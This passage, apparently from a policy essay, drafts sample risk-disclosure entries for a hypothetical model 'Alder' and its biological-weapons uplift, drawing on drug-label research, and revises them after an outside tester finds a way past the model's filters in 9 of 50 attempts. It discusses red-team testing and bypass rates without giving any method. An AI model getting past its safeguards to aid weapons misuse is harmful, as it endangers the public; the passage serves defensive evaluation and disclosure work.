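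A list of limitations may have less effect than a plain rating. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public* (Büchter, Betsch and colleagues, 2020), 1,633 Germans read about a fictitious tinnitus drug. Of those given two reasons for doubt, 56% thought the drug might help, compared with 47% of those given three. The groups given one and three reasons did not differ significantly. The entry therefore starts with the rating "weak", gives the reasons briefly and states what they mean for the regulator's decision.

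The line on unknowns makes awkward gaps harder to leave out. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which labels for new cancer drugs included fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers considered important. The request to check every channel comes from Anthropic's experience with its feedback platforms, where the filters were off for eleven months.

A regulator would also benefit from seeing how well the safeguards work as the number of attempts grows. OpenAI reports one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra this way. If 50 attempts are allowed, for example, the model passes only if all 50 fail. Alder's developer tested single attempts, so it can calculate a result for repeated attempts but hasn't tested the safeguards against attackers who learn from their failures.

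### The entry for a business user

| Alder and biological weapons | Entry of 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Severity | Misuse of your product could, at worst, contribute to an attack that kills thousands of people. |
| Size of effect | With safeguards off, 7 of 20 beginners completed a harmless stand-in task, compared with 4 of 20 without Alder. |
| Strength of evidence | Weak. The difference could be chance, but a real effect could also be larger. |
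| Safeguards | Alder's filters stopped all 600 test attempts. A determined person may still find a way past them. |
| Unknown | Whether any of your customers will try, and whether changes you make to Alder will weaken its safeguards. |
| What to do | If customers can ask your product open-ended biology questions, verify who they are and report suspicious requests. If they can't, you need no extra checks for this risk. Don't block ordinary biology. |
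| Next review | 3 May 2027. The developer will email you about any earlier change. |

The instructions are specific because drug warnings seem to work better when they state what to do. The entry recommends checks only where they could help and discourages needless blocking, to avoid both the overreaction and the neglect that followed the antidepressant warnings.

The word "weak" could make some businesses skip the checks. In one of Schneider and colleagues' two experiments, people who read that the evidence was low quality were less willing to wear eye protection. The entry therefore adds that a real effect could be larger than the one measured.

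A business may also want to know whether a rival model is safer. Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for health insurers, who need to compare a new drug with existing treatments, but companies often test it only against a placebo. One developer's trial can't show how its model compares with rivals, but outside evaluators could find out by running the same test on several models.

### The entry for the public

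| Could Alder help someone make a biological weapon? | Entry of 1 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| How bad could it be? | An attack could kill thousands of people. |
| Does Alder help? | It might. On a harmless test task, 7 of 20 beginners succeeded with Alder and 4 of 20 without it. |
| How good is the evidence? | Weak. The difference could be chance. |
| What prevents misuse? | Filters stopped all 600 test attempts, but they may not stop every real one. |
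| What does nobody know? | How likely an attack is. |
| What should I do? | You don't need to stop using Alder, because that wouldn't protect you from an attack. You can ask your representatives how they check AI safeguards. |
| When is the next check? | 3 May 2027 |

This entry leaves out the 0.5% bound because a reader could easily mistake it for the chance of an attack. It is also short, because Yang and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,119 adults in which extra explanatory text made people understand a drug's side effects less well.

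They also recommend that regulators choose the most important messages in advance and set a separate pass mark for each. For Alder, these include that nobody knows how likely an attack is and that the filters could fail. If most test readers understood the rest of the entry but took "stopped all 600" as a guarantee, the developer should rewrite that line, even if the average score was high.

### What supporters of each view would change

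Supporters of risk categories would put a risk level at the top and attach safeguards to it. The trial can neither establish nor rule out that Alder gives meaningful help, so an alert level below the main threshold would fit. They would also want the developer to say in advance what result would raise Alder's level, such as a larger trial in which the whole interval lies above zero.

People who prefer a written judgement would object that the entries leave readers to combine the lines themselves. They would want the developer to estimate the number and skill of attackers, give a range for the overall risk and explain its reasons. A regulator could use that range to decide how much to spend on preparing for an attack. But the developer would have to say that the range was based mostly on judgement, because the 40 beginners and 600 attempts provide no information about the number of attackers.

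Supporters of standard evidence reports would keep the short entries but link each line to a numbered section of a full report. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a model can look less dangerous than it is if the developer tests it only with safeguards on. Alder's trial avoids this problem by testing with safeguards off, and every entry should keep the words "safeguards off" or link to them.

### The revision of 15 March 2027

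On 8 March, an outside tester reports a new way past Alder's filters. The developer tries it 50 times with harmless requests and gets through nine times. It changes the filters on 12 March, and the method then fails in 300 further attempts. Three days later, the developer publishes a revised entry for business users.

| | Status | Entry of 15 March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Unchanged | As on 1 February |
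| Size of effect | Unchanged | As on 1 February |
| Strength of evidence | Unchanged | As on 1 February |
| Safeguards | Changed | A newly reported method got past the filters in 9 of 50 attempts. Since a fix on 12 March, it has failed in all 300. The earlier result, no failures in 600 attempts, covers only the methods tested then. |
| Unknown | Added | Whether anyone misused this method before the fix, and whether similar methods still work. |
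| What to do | Added | If customers can ask open-ended biology questions, review conversations from 1 February to 12 March and report anything suspicious. |
| Next review | Brought forward | 29 March 2027, instead of 3 May |

The trial measured what people could do with the safeguards off, so the size of the effect stays the same, and a level based only on capability would not change. But a written judgement of overall risk probably should change, at least until the developer has searched its records for earlier use of the method.

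Before the fix, the method worked 18% of the time (95% interval about 10% to 31%). Someone who knew it and made ten independent tries would have had about an 86% chance of getting through at least once, while people who didn't know it may have had almost no chance. The developer should therefore not add the 50 attempts to the original 600 and announce a failure rate of 1.4%, because that figure would describe hardly any real attacker.

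The developer also can't estimate a failure rate by counting the reports it receives. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance advises against using voluntary reports to assign a side effect to a frequency category. It recommends the rule of three instead. For the repaired flaw, 300 attempts without a failure give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate, twice the original bound. The bound is higher because the developer has tested this method fewer times, not because the filters have become worse.

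The regulator's entry needs the same changes, with the details of the method in the confidential annex. In the public entry, the line on filters becomes "In March, a tester found a way past the filters. The developer has fixed it, but other ways may exist." Yang and colleagues recommend a visible date and an archive of old versions for digital drug information, so the February entries should stay online, marked as out of date. The new entries still give no probability of an attack, because one tester's discovery doesn't show how many other people were trying to get past the filters.
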